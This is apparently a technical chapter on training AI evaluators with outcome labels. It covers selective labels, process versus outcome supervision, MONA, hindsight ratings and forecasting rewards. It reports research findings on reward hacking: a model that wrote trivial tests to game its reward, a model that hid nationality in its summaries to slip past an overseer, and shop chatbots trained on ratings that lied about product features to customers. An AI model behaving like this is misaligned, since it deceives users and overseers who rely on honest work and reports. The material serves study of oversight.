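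*The Selective Labels Problem* offers a method called contraction, which compares a model with human decision makers by using differences in how lenient they are. Suppose two maintainers each receive 100 similar patches. The lenient one merges 80 and the strict one merges 50. The developer takes the lenient maintainer's 80 merged patches, whose outcomes are all available, and has the model reject the 30 it scores as riskiest. If fewer of the remaining 50 failed than of the strict maintainer's 50, the model chose better at the same merge rate. The developer doesn't have to guess how rejected patches would have turned out, but the method works only if the two maintainers receive comparable work. It also leaves out the 20 patches that even the lenient maintainer rejected.

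Software developers have a more direct option, which is to run a random sample of the rejected patches in a test environment and see which ones fail. Courts don't have this option because they cannot release a random sample of the defendants that judges consider dangerous.

### Predictions that change outcomes

Even complete outcome data can mislead once people act on a model's predictions. A recommendation can help bring about the success it predicts, as beginner tags do by drawing newcomers to an issue, and a warning can help prevent the failure it predicts. Suppose an evaluator correctly gives patches to a payment system a 40% chance of failure. Reviewers start reading these patches more closely and repair three-quarters of the faulty ones before merging, so only 10% fail. A model retrained on the new outcomes will predict 10%. If the reviewers then stop reading so closely, the failure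 rate will return to 40%.

The retrained model predicted its labels correctly, but the reviewers needed to know the risk *without* extra review. The same intervention effect appeared in the earlier example of tutored students. For an opportunity, such as a loan, Guerdan and colleagues instead want to predict what would happen if the person received it. They cite work by Coston and others showing that models that don't account for the effect of help underestimate risk for high-risk people who respond well to it.

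To avoid this, the developer can record which patches received extra review and give a random share only ordinary review. This does little harm when the patches are minor, but in a payment system it would let through some faults that extra review could have caught.

### Rewarding any route to a result

A different objection is that when outcomes serve as rewards for a model that takes actions, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour came before a good recorded result, including behaviour the developer would have forbidden. *Outcome supervision* gives the model feedback only on the final result, while *process supervision* gives feedback on the individual steps.

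Uesato and colleagues compared outcome supervision with process supervision by training a language model to solve school maths problems. For outcome supervision, they had the model generate many solutions and trained it further on those that reached the correct answer. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate complete solutions written by people. The model gave wrong answers at similar rates, 23.5% with outcome supervision and 22.3% with process supervision.

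Human annotators then checked the reasoning in solutions whose final answer was right. They found at least one mistake in 19.8% of the solutions from the outcome-supervised model and 11.4% of those from the process-supervised model. One solution reached the correct number of face masks by claiming that "there are 2 days in a day". The annotators often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The rates were 7.9% and 4.8% when counting only mistakes that both annotators reported, and 31.7% and 18.0% when counting mistakes that either reported. The outcome-supervised model did worse by all three measures, although the size of the gap is uncertain.

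Outcome supervision needed one to four tokens of human-written text per problem, compared with hundreds for a complete solution. Uesato and colleagues recommend it where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process supervision in most other cases.

They also expect the two methods to differ more outside maths. In maths, wrong reasoning usually makes a correct answer less likely, but manipulating users may raise the satisfaction they report. An assistant rewarded for overall satisfaction could learn to steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action as it happens, an action earns no extra reward for changing the user's preferences later.

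Stuhlmüller and Byun made a broader case for process supervision in a 2022 post for the AI research organisation Ought. In one of their examples, a business adviser trained on outcomes learns from the returns on past trades, product launches and hires, and favours actions that look good in hindsight. An adviser trained on process imitates actions that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, considers good in advance.

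Ought prefers the second adviser for two reasons. In the short term, process supervision lets developers apply machine learning to work that has no accessible outcomes, such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. In the long term, it helps avoid catastrophes caused by systems that game their outcome measures. The short-term reason is convincing wherever results take decades. The long-term reason depends on whether supervisors can tell good steps from bad ones, since a label for a step is usually another human judgement.

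### Approval in place of later results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a version of this idea at Google DeepMind called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The Alignment Forum post *Thoughts on process-based supervision* treats MONA as a newer name for what Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for an action includes the rewards that follow it:

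reward now + expected later rewards

An early action can therefore pay off by making a later test easier to pass. MONA trains each action on a different sum:

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful beforehand.

In one experiment, a language model worked on programming problems in two steps. It first wrote test cases, which another language model scored for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that almost any program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests.

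The MONA model received the same scores, but the reward for the program no longer affected how it was trained to write tests. It earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. The experiment was artificial in that the researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer", because it already solved such problems too well to leave room for improvement.

MONA's drawback is that a model cannot learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later considered it brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved of it in advance. The researchers therefore do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most cheating. They intend it for much more capable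 systems.

The approval also has to be independent of the result. In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then made each decision from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. In one version, they calculated the approval for a summary by having a fixed copy of the model decide and scoring the result. The model being trained learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, which is what MONA is supposed to prevent.

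When approval doesn't depend on results, the overseer's errors reenter the training signal. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not prevent sycophancy, since a flattering answer can win approval in a single step. The model also gains if it persuades the overseer that an action is better than it is. Developers who choose MONA accept these errors in return for protection against schemes that unfold over several steps.

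### Training an evaluator and training an agent

Most of the safety objection concerns agents. A model that sorts issues for beginners does not write patches or tests. Training rewards it for predicting results that other people produced, so it cannot raise its score by cheating to produce a good result. For such a model, the main concerns with outcome labels are noise, selection and the effects of acting on predictions.

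When an evaluator's score becomes another model's reward, that model is rewarded for anything the evaluator associates with good results, whether or not a person would accept it. Farquhar and colleagues describe this danger for an overseer who relies on a prediction market. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without understanding why it worked. An accurate evaluator trained on outcomes could cause the same mistake.

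An evaluator trained on outcomes can be a safer reward than the outcome itself. Uesato and colleagues trained one model directly on whether its answers were correct and another on the scores of a reward model that had learned from correct answers. Among solutions with the right answer, the share with reasoning mistakes was 12.4% with the direct method and 5.5% with the reward model, probably because the reward model had learned to recognise sound steps. OpenAI's later study, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, found that a reward model trained on the steps themselves was even more reliable, but says it is unknown how far this extends beyond maths.

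Ought also describes a compromise for the business adviser. The adviser imitates actions that people would choose in advance, and a separate model trained on long-term results selects among those that look equally good. Similarly, a software project's maintainers could decide which patches are acceptable, and an evaluator trained on outcomes could pick the one least likely to need repair. The evaluator could still pick badly, and the maintainers could still accept a patch they should have rejected, but the evaluator could not select a patch the maintainers had rejected, however high its predicted score.

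## Labels given after the result is known

Developers need labels made after the result is known if they want to train an evaluator on outcomes or check one that learned from opinions. People can rate advice again after seeing its results. Researchers can try out ideas that judges have already scored and then ask for new scores. Developers can also train a model on questions whose answers can be checked later, such as who will become prime minister.

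### Rating advice in hindsight

A *hindsight label* is a judgement that someone gives after seeing the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose using such labels in place of RLHF's immediate ratings. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, because a language model simulates the consequences. Their main test was an artificial shop where a chatbot helps customers choose between three products. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the customer can't. Training works as follows:

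1. A language model plays a customer who needs a particular feature, such as a TV with 8K resolution, and asks the chatbot which products have it.
2. The simulated customer buys a product or leaves.
3. A language model simulates the result, for example that the TV turns out not to have 8K resolution.
4. The simulated customer, who now knows the result, compares this visit with a visit to another shop's chatbot and picks the better service.
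5. A training algorithm makes the chatbot more likely to produce conversations like the preferred one.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step, so customers judge the service by what they expect from the purchase, and the chatbot can change that expectation. Suppose a suitable TV is worth 1 to the customer and an unsuitable one −1. If the chatbot truthfully says it doesn't know a TV's resolution, the customer may give the TV a 50% chance of being suitable and expect a value of 0. If the chatbot falsely says the TV has 8K resolution, the customer may be 95% sure it is suitable and expect a value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the lie gets a better rating for the same TV.

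A simulated result removes this incentive as long as the simulator does not use the conversation. A TV without 8K resolution then scores −1 however the chatbot described it, and the chatbot gets a higher score only when the customer makes a better purchase. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the simulator makes mistakes, because nothing the chatbot says can influence them. But the mistakes still end up in the labels. If a simulator wrongly predicted that a herbal remedy would work, a chatbot would be rewarded for recommending it.

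The researchers measured success by "true utility", which is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,860 when a suitable TV costs $1,438 scores 0.77. In one simulated test, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility was −0.71. Hindsight training lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18.

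They then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned half to each kind of chatbot. Participants rated the service straight after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product had the required feature, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
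| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost equal, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better chatbot. On average, customers of the RLHF chatbot scored below 0, the score for leaving without buying anything.

People rated the finished chatbots, but a language model supplied all the feedback used in training. In a separate check, the model's choice between two shops matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. With only ten scenarios, a model that agreed with the majority 80% of the time would still match all ten about one time in ten. The shopping task was also much simpler than most situations in which people ask for advice. The researchers gave participants their requirements, and participants learned within minutes whether they had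 bought the right thing, whereas someone who follows a chatbot's career advice may wait years for a result.

Labels given in hindsight also reflect only what the customer finds out. Liang and colleagues report one failure in which a chatbot trained this way presented a $950 dishwasher as the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The customer got the required feature and had no reason to complain. The researchers also tried training with full information about the products, but real customers rarely get that.

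### Trying out research ideas

Running a simulator cannot reveal what the simulator gets wrong about the world. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) instead had people carry out research ideas, to test whether the ideas lived up to the scores experts had given them in an earlier study. Those experts had scored a language model's ideas for new ways of prompting language models higher than human researchers' ideas.

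The team recruited 43 experienced researchers. Each chose preferred topics and received a random idea from one of those topics, without being told its source. People had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours. Each wrote a short paper. A panel of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

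| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but those differences are not statistically significant when each idea counts once. The drops give a clearer result because they compare each idea with itself, so differences in quality between ideas matter less.

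The early scores were also a poor guide to which ideas in each group would do well. The correlation between an idea's scores before and after the experiments ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The groups had only 19 and 24 ideas, so a modest positive relationship is still possible.

The reviewers' comments help to explain the drop. Before the experiments, some gave high scores because they assumed the method would work. Afterwards they could see whether it had, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. The researchers could not carry out some of the AI ideas in full. Six of these called for studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with cheaper automatic evaluation, but leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

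The later scores are still opinions. Reviewers of a finished paper have seen the results, but they may also be judging how well someone ran and described the experiments.

These labels are expensive. At the study's rates of $20 an hour, a $600 completion bonus and $50 per review, each idea cost about $2,850, excluding computing. At that price, one label for each of the roughly 33,000 prompts that InstructGPT's contractors ranked would cost about $94 million. RecGFI avoided this expense by using results that GitHub had already recorded.

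### Forecasts that events settle

News reports and betting sites also record results at no cost to the developer. To train on them, a developer collects questions about events, gives the model only information from before a chosen date, and asks for a probability. Once the result is known, a formula calculates a reward from the forecast and the result.

A common choice is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so the reward is the negative of the score. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that always answering 50% scores 0.25.

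The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means forecasters get the lowest (best) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. A reward for only choosing the more likely side would be the same for both forecasts.

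In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. They also gave it news headlines from before each forecast date. Their best version also trained on about 100,000 computer-generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question. On 1,265 later questions it scored 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.215 for the original model and 0.202 for o1, a much larger OpenAI model. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so training on outcomes closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market.

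A proper score can still produce overconfident forecasts if the training algorithm distorts it. The standard algorithm samples several forecasts for each question and rescales their rewards to a common spread, which weakens the extra penalty for a confident mistake. A model trained this way put 39.3% of its forecasts in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without the rescaling. The model trained with rescaling gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) also leaves out the rescaling, to keep the incentive for honest probabilities.

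Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) got a larger gain from the same approach in *Future-as-Label*. They trained a model on 5,120 questions generated from news. A separate language model settled each question from later reports without seeing the forecasts, so the forecaster could not get a better label by persuading it. On 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, training improved the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. All four researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which offers a platform for generating such data, so independent tests are especially useful.

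In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 questions from news articles. They used questions with short free-text answers instead of yes-or-no questions, which even bad reasoning has a good chance of getting right. Their 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier-type score on 302 later questions than a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model.

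When the reward for free-text answers was the Brier-type score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, since a correct guess made with low confidence earned very little. Adding a bonus for correct answers reduced this to about 4%. The bonus doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still does best by stating an honest one.

A comparison with another model can make a forecaster look better than it is. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained an agent that searches for its own evidence. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, where lower is better, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than either.

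### How answers leak into past questions

Waiting for events is slow, so most of these studies use questions that have already been settled and try to hide the answers. Search engines make the answers hard to hide. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for evidence on 393 settled questions and told Google to return only pages from before each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. The figure was 55% with DuckDuckGo.

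Some pages leaked later information because the website had updated them or given them the wrong date, and others because they showed recent headlines beside an old article. A page could also reveal an answer through what it left out. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 mentioned no war, which helped to answer whether there would be one by 2024. The order of search results can also reveal later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, ranked pages about American politics highly, although the date gained its political meaning only in 2021.

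El Lahib and colleagues tested the effect on 93 questions for which Google had revealed the answer. A language model scored 0.242 when given only pages without later information and 0.108 when given pages with strong leaks. The average effect across all questions would be smaller, because the researchers chose these 93 for their leaks.

A model may also have learned the answer in training if the event happened before its training data ended. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) recommends testing on questions that were still open during training. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) instead estimates how much this knowledge improves a model's score on past questions, so that researchers can adjust for it.

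Leaks in the training data can harm a model as well as inflate its score. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues selected contained the answer in their text. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question instead of reasoning about the event. After the researchers removed the leaks, training improved the model.

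*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the problem by training agents on questions that are still open when they answer. The agents' forecasts generally improved over eight consecutive days of training. However, the developer has to wait for every label.

### What events can settle

A question needs a clear answer by a known date from a source that both sides of a bet would accept, as with "Will this politician resign by June?" This rules out questions like "Was this reply kind?" The available questions also cover the world unevenly. Chandak and colleagues note that betting and forecasting sites have too many questions about American politics, and their own questions cover only what newspapers report. They left out questions with numerical answers and did not attempt long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them.

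A model trained on elections and court cases has not learned which of two chatbot answers would help a user more. A developer can sometimes turn an evaluation into a forecast, for example by asking whether anyone will revert a patch within 90 days. People who act on the forecast may change the result, though.

### Planning the collection

Before seeing any outcomes, a developer who collects them should decide what counts as the outcome, how long to wait, what to do about missing cases and whom to observe. Otherwise the developer can easily settle on the definition or deadline that makes the model look best. Si and colleagues guarded against this by registering their design and hypotheses in advance.

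Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot gives good advice on dripping taps. It needs a specific outcome that leaves little room for dispute, such as "the tap did not drip in the second week after the conversation", because "the advice worked" is too vague. It also needs a rule for unclear cases. *Future-as-Label* discarded questions that its language model could not settle with confidence. If those questions were also harder to forecast, discarding them would have made the test scores too high.

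The waiting time should be the same for every item. If a developer gathers settled questions in June, including some that ask whether an event will happen by December, the December questions already settled will generally be those where the event has happened. A model trained on them would learn to answer "yes". Turtel and colleagues (2025) limited their test set to questions originally due to close by the time they collected the data.

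A judge who waits longer sees more of a decision's consequences. In the mathematical model that Liang and colleagues use, each step after the decision counts for a fixed fraction of the step before it. If that fraction is 90%, a judge who stops after five steps misses 59% of the total weight, and one who stops after 20 misses 12%. Two weeks may be long enough to judge a tap repair, but pension advice could take decades to judge, and the company would have to settle for an earlier sign of success.

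Some outcomes will be missing, often for reasons related to the result. In the study of research ideas, 66 people started and 43 finished. Most of the rest left for personal reasons, but one project ended because the idea was too vague to carry out. The researchers excluded that project, even though its failure was a bad result for the idea.

The company could correct for missing replies by contacting a random sample of the people who don't reply. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users answer a follow-up message, and 70% of them report a working tap. The company then phones 50 of the other 400 at random, reaches them all and finds that only 40% have a working tap. The estimated success rate for all 1,000 is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%, compared with 70% among those who answered the message.

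The follow-up should also include people who did not act on the advice. In the shop study, participants who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. If the chatbot had wrongly told them that no TV had 8K resolution, they would not have found out, so the mistake could not have lowered their second rating. The company should therefore draw its sample from everyone who asked about a tap, before it knows who acted on the advice.

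## Correcting many cheap labels with a few outcomes

A company that has followed up 400 users who asked about dripping taps may have another 10,000 answers with no follow-up. A language model can grade all of them cheaply, but its grades are only proxy labels. The company can use the 400 outcomes to measure how far off the grades are and correct for the error.

### Estimating a success rate

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two kinds of label with a formula that survey statisticians know as the difference estimator:

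estimate = average cheap label + average of (outcome − cheap label)

The first average covers the 10,000 answers without outcomes, and the second covers the 400 with outcomes. Suppose the grader approves 80% of the 10,000, and the 400 turn out as follows.

| | Advice worked | Advice failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader approved | 240 | 84 | 324 |
| Grader rejected | 8 | 68 | 76 |
| Total | 248 | 152 | 400 |

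The difference between outcome and label is −1 for the 84 failures the grader approved, +1 for the 8 successes it rejected, and 0 for the rest. The correction is (8 − 84) / 400 = −0.19, so the estimated success rate is 80% − 19% = 61%.

This removes the grader's bias on average, however bad the grader is, provided the company draws the 400 at random from the same population as the 10,000 and has not used them to train the grader. If the 400 include only people who chose to answer a message, their outcomes are selective labels, and the correction may be wrong for everyone else.

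The standard error of the estimate is:

√(variance of the differences / 400 + variance of the grades / 10,000)

Here the standard error is √(0.194 / 400 + 0.16 / 10,000), or about 2.2 percentage points. The 400 outcomes alone give an estimate of 62% with a standard error of 2.4 points. Adding the 10,000 grades reduces the standard error as much as following up about 70 more people would.

Grading more answers would barely help, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 400 differences. A grader that made a quarter as many mistakes of each kind would help much more, making the estimate as precise as one from nearly 1,500 outcomes alone.

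A very poor grader can make this estimate *less* precise than the outcomes alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this by giving the grades a weight, λ:

estimate = average outcome in the sample + λ × (average grade outside the sample − average grade in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grades. The best weight here is about 0.61, which gives 62% + 0.61 × (80% − 81%) = 61.4%, with a standard error of 2.1 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with yes-or-no labels and a large sample, no other standard estimator is more precise. Even so, combining the 400 outcomes with unlimited grades from this grader would only be as precise as using about 543 outcomes alone.

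### Corrected language-model graders

An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, uses the grader's error rates. In the table, the grader approved 97% of the answers that worked and 55% of those that failed. If θ is the success rate, the grader should approve this share of all answers:

0.97 × θ + 0.55 × (1 − θ)

Setting this equal to 80% and solving with the unrounded rates gives a success rate of about 60%. The standard error is 4.4 points, almost twice what the 400 outcomes alone give. Solving for θ requires dividing by the difference between the two approval rates, about 0.42, which magnifies every error in the estimates. If a grader approved successes and failures at nearly the same rate, the difference would be near zero and the result would be almost meaningless.

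Chen and colleagues compared these methods on votes from Chatbot Arena. The votes compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, and two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, graded the same pairs of answers. The researchers used a random 10% of the votes for the correction, about 41 to 49 per pair of models, and repeated this 1,000 times. Without any correction, some graders' 90% confidence intervals never contained the true win rate. The corrected intervals contained it about as often as they should, or more often, but their average widths differed greatly:

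- PPI++: 27 to 30 percentage points
- The original prediction-powered method: 35 to 44 points
- Error-rate correction: 76 to 96 points, which is most of the possible range

Even the best of these shows no sign that the graders added precision, since by the usual formula 41 to 49 votes without any grader give a 90% interval of about 23 to 26 points. The error rates that Chen and colleagues report imply that ideally weighted grades would have added only as much precision as about 2% to 25% more votes. With so few votes, errors in estimating the weight could easily cancel that gain.

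Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when error-rate correction is more precise than using the human labels alone. Their formula assumes many human labels and unlimited free grades from the AI grader. If the grader is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers, it must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to help. With such a grader that is right 90% of the time, the correction helps when the true success rate is between about 17% and 83%.

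None of the seven graders tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Because the same model can be worth using on one task but not another, a developer has to check the grader on the task it will be used for.

These studies treat human votes as the truth, so they correct a grader towards what people prefer. The same formulas work with outcomes.

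### When a correction is reused

Error-rate correction can justify its wide intervals because it stays accurate when the chatbot's success rate changes, as long as the grader's error rates don't. Suppose the company improves its chatbot so that 80% of the advice works, while the grader still approves 97% of successes and 55% of failures. The grader will approve about 88% of the new answers. Subtracting the old correction of 19 points gives 69%, which is far too low. Solving for the success rate with the old error rates gives the correct 80%.

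Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They kept the true success rate at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the data used for the correction. Only the error-rate method stayed unbiased. This method estimates the grader's performance on successes and failures separately, so when failures are rare, researchers can deliberately add more of them to the correction data, as long as they are typical failures.

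The advantage disappears if the grader's error rates change. Suppose a second chatbot gives advice that works only 55% of the time, but its bad advice is more convincing and the grader approves 70% of it. The grader approves 85% of this chatbot's answers overall, and correcting that figure with the grader's error rates on the first chatbot gives an estimate of 71%. The company would then choose the second chatbot, although the first is better.

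*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections based on small samples can be unstable. Its results on biology questions show that diagnostic checks can reveal an unreliable comparison between models but cannot fully repair it when the grader is poor. The safest course is to collect outcomes on a new random sample for each model, which also makes the prediction-powered method valid again.

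### Correcting labels during training

A corrected success rate measures how well a company's chatbot does overall, but an evaluator needs to learn which answers work. A developer who knows the proxy labels' error rates can change the loss function so that training on those labels has the same effect, on average, as training on outcomes. Natarajan and others published this method in 2013.

Let *a* again be the probability that a good item gets the label 1, and *b* the probability that a bad item does. Let L₁ be the usual loss if the correct answer is 1, and L₀ the loss if it is 0. The corrected losses are:

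- For an item labelled 1: ((1 − *b*) × L₁ − (1 − *a*) × L₀) / (*a* − *b*)
- For an item labelled 0: (*a* × L₀ − *b* × L₁) / (*a* − *b*)

In the earlier example, maintainers tagged 90% of the issues a beginner could solve and 30% of the others. The corrected loss is 1.17 × L₁ − 0.17 × L₀ for a tagged issue and 1.5 × L₀ − 0.5 × L₁ for an untagged one. A solvable issue has a tag nine times out of ten, so its average loss is:

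0.9 × (1.17 × L₁ − 0.17 × L₀) + 0.1 × (1.5 × L₀ − 0.5 × L₁) = L₁

That is the loss it would have had with a correct label. The same calculation for an unsolvable issue gives L₀. As with the corrected grader, dividing by *a* − *b* magnifies random errors, so weak labels require many more examples.

This works only if *a* and *b* are the same for every item. The confident and hedged answers from earlier show what happens otherwise. Raters approved 90% of all correct answers, 70% of confident wrong answers and 30% of hedged wrong ones. A developer who ignores tone would estimate *b* as the average of the last two, 50%. Approval was 82% for confident answers and 66% for hedged ones, so the correction gives:

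- Confident: (0.82 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 80% correct
- Hedged: (0.66 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 40% correct

Both kinds were correct 60% of the time. The correction gets the overall average right but widens the false gap between the two kinds from 16 points to 40. When it uses separate error rates for each tone, it gives the correct 60% for both. The developer therefore has to know which features affect the errors and have enough outcomes to estimate the rates for each group.

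### Error rates that depend on the decision

A label's error rates can also depend on what someone did after making a prediction. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) re-examined health costs as a label for medical need. Among patients without high need, the cost label wrongly marked 64% of those enrolled in the care programme as needy, compared with 37% of those not enrolled. Among patients with high need, it missed 13% of those enrolled and 39% of those not enrolled. This is probably because enrolled patients got closer medical attention, which raised their costs whatever their need.

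The researchers' method corrects the loss separately for each decision, such as enrolling a patient or not. It then gives more weight to kinds of people who rarely received that decision, so that the training data resemble the whole population. This weighting works only if the data include everything that influenced both the decisions and the outcomes.

In a simulation with 60,000 examples, a model trained on true outcomes was 77% accurate. The corrected model was 73% to 75% accurate when it used the true error rates and 65% to 69% accurate when it used estimates. A model trained without accounting for either the label errors or the effect of the decision was 47% to 56% accurate.

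Estimating error rates without any outcomes requires assumptions about the target. One such assumption is that some items are certain to succeed, in which case the highest predicted probability of a label should equal *a*. Suppose the most suitable issue for beginners has only an 85% chance of being solved. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3, its chance of being tagged is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 81%, so a developer who assumed it was certain to be solved would estimate *a* as 0.81 instead of 0.9.

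Guerdan and colleagues encountered this problem in data from a health-insurance experiment in Oregon, to which they had added label errors of known size. No group of patients had a predicted risk of a new chronic condition much above 85%, and corrections that assumed some patients were certain to develop one did badly. The method did well when the researchers used the known average rate and assumed that some patients had almost no risk. A developer could estimate such an average from a random follow-up, but would need one for each decision.

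### Modelling how the label arises

*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) includes the source of the errors in the model. One layer describes how the features affect the target outcome, which the model treats as unobserved. A second layer describes how the outcome and the features together produce the label. For each unknown quantity, the developer also supplies a *prior*, a range of plausible values based on outside knowledge.

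Their main example uses diagnosis as a proxy for diabetes. Earlier research estimated that 16% of diabetic people with health insurance in the United States were undiagnosed, compared with 29% of those without. If 20% of both groups had diabetes, only 16.8% of insured people and 14.2% of uninsured people would be diagnosed with it. A model trained on diagnoses would therefore understate everyone's risk, especially that of people with the least access to care.

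In the researchers' model, people get a diagnosis once their illness passes a severity threshold, which is higher for uninsured people. They set the thresholds from the earlier estimates, fitted the model to national survey data, and checked the results against blood tests from the same survey. The model's predicted risks closely matched the blood tests for both groups, and were about as good as those of a model trained on the tests. Classification accuracy changed little, from 85.8% to 86.2%. The main benefit was better estimates of risk, which matter when a clinic decides whom to test.

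The diabetes model had unusually good outside information. To show what happens without it, Mikhaeil and colleagues simulate the earlier problem of predicting crime from arrests, where the records reveal only the combined effect of policing and crime. The model can give good predictions if its prior for the effect of neighbourhood on crime is right, but a wrong prior brings back the bias. They recommend running the model with a range of assumptions in such cases and reporting how much the predictions change.

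A company training an AI evaluator could get the missing information from a small set of outcomes. It could follow up random samples of confident and hedged answers, estimate the raters' errors on each kind, and use those estimates as priors. The predictions would then also reflect the uncertainty from having only a few outcomes.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Sometimes even a few outcomes take years to arrive. Medical researchers who cannot wait may use an early result, such as blood pressure, in place of a later one, such as death. They call the early result a *surrogate*. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a trial can rely on one. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also satisfy this condition:

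P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict the outcome any better. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome must therefore show up in the surrogate. A strong correlation between surrogate and outcome is not enough, because the treatment may also affect the outcome in ways the surrogate doesn't capture.

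A single surrogate rarely meets this condition, so in 2019 Athey, Chetty and others proposed combining several into a *surrogate index*. Researchers use older records to fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early results. They then apply the model to both groups in a new experiment, and the difference between the groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect. The early results together must satisfy Prentice's condition, and they must predict the outcome in the same way in the old records and the new experiment. In a job-training experiment in California, researchers could have used this method to estimate the nine-year effect on employment from the first 18 months of data.

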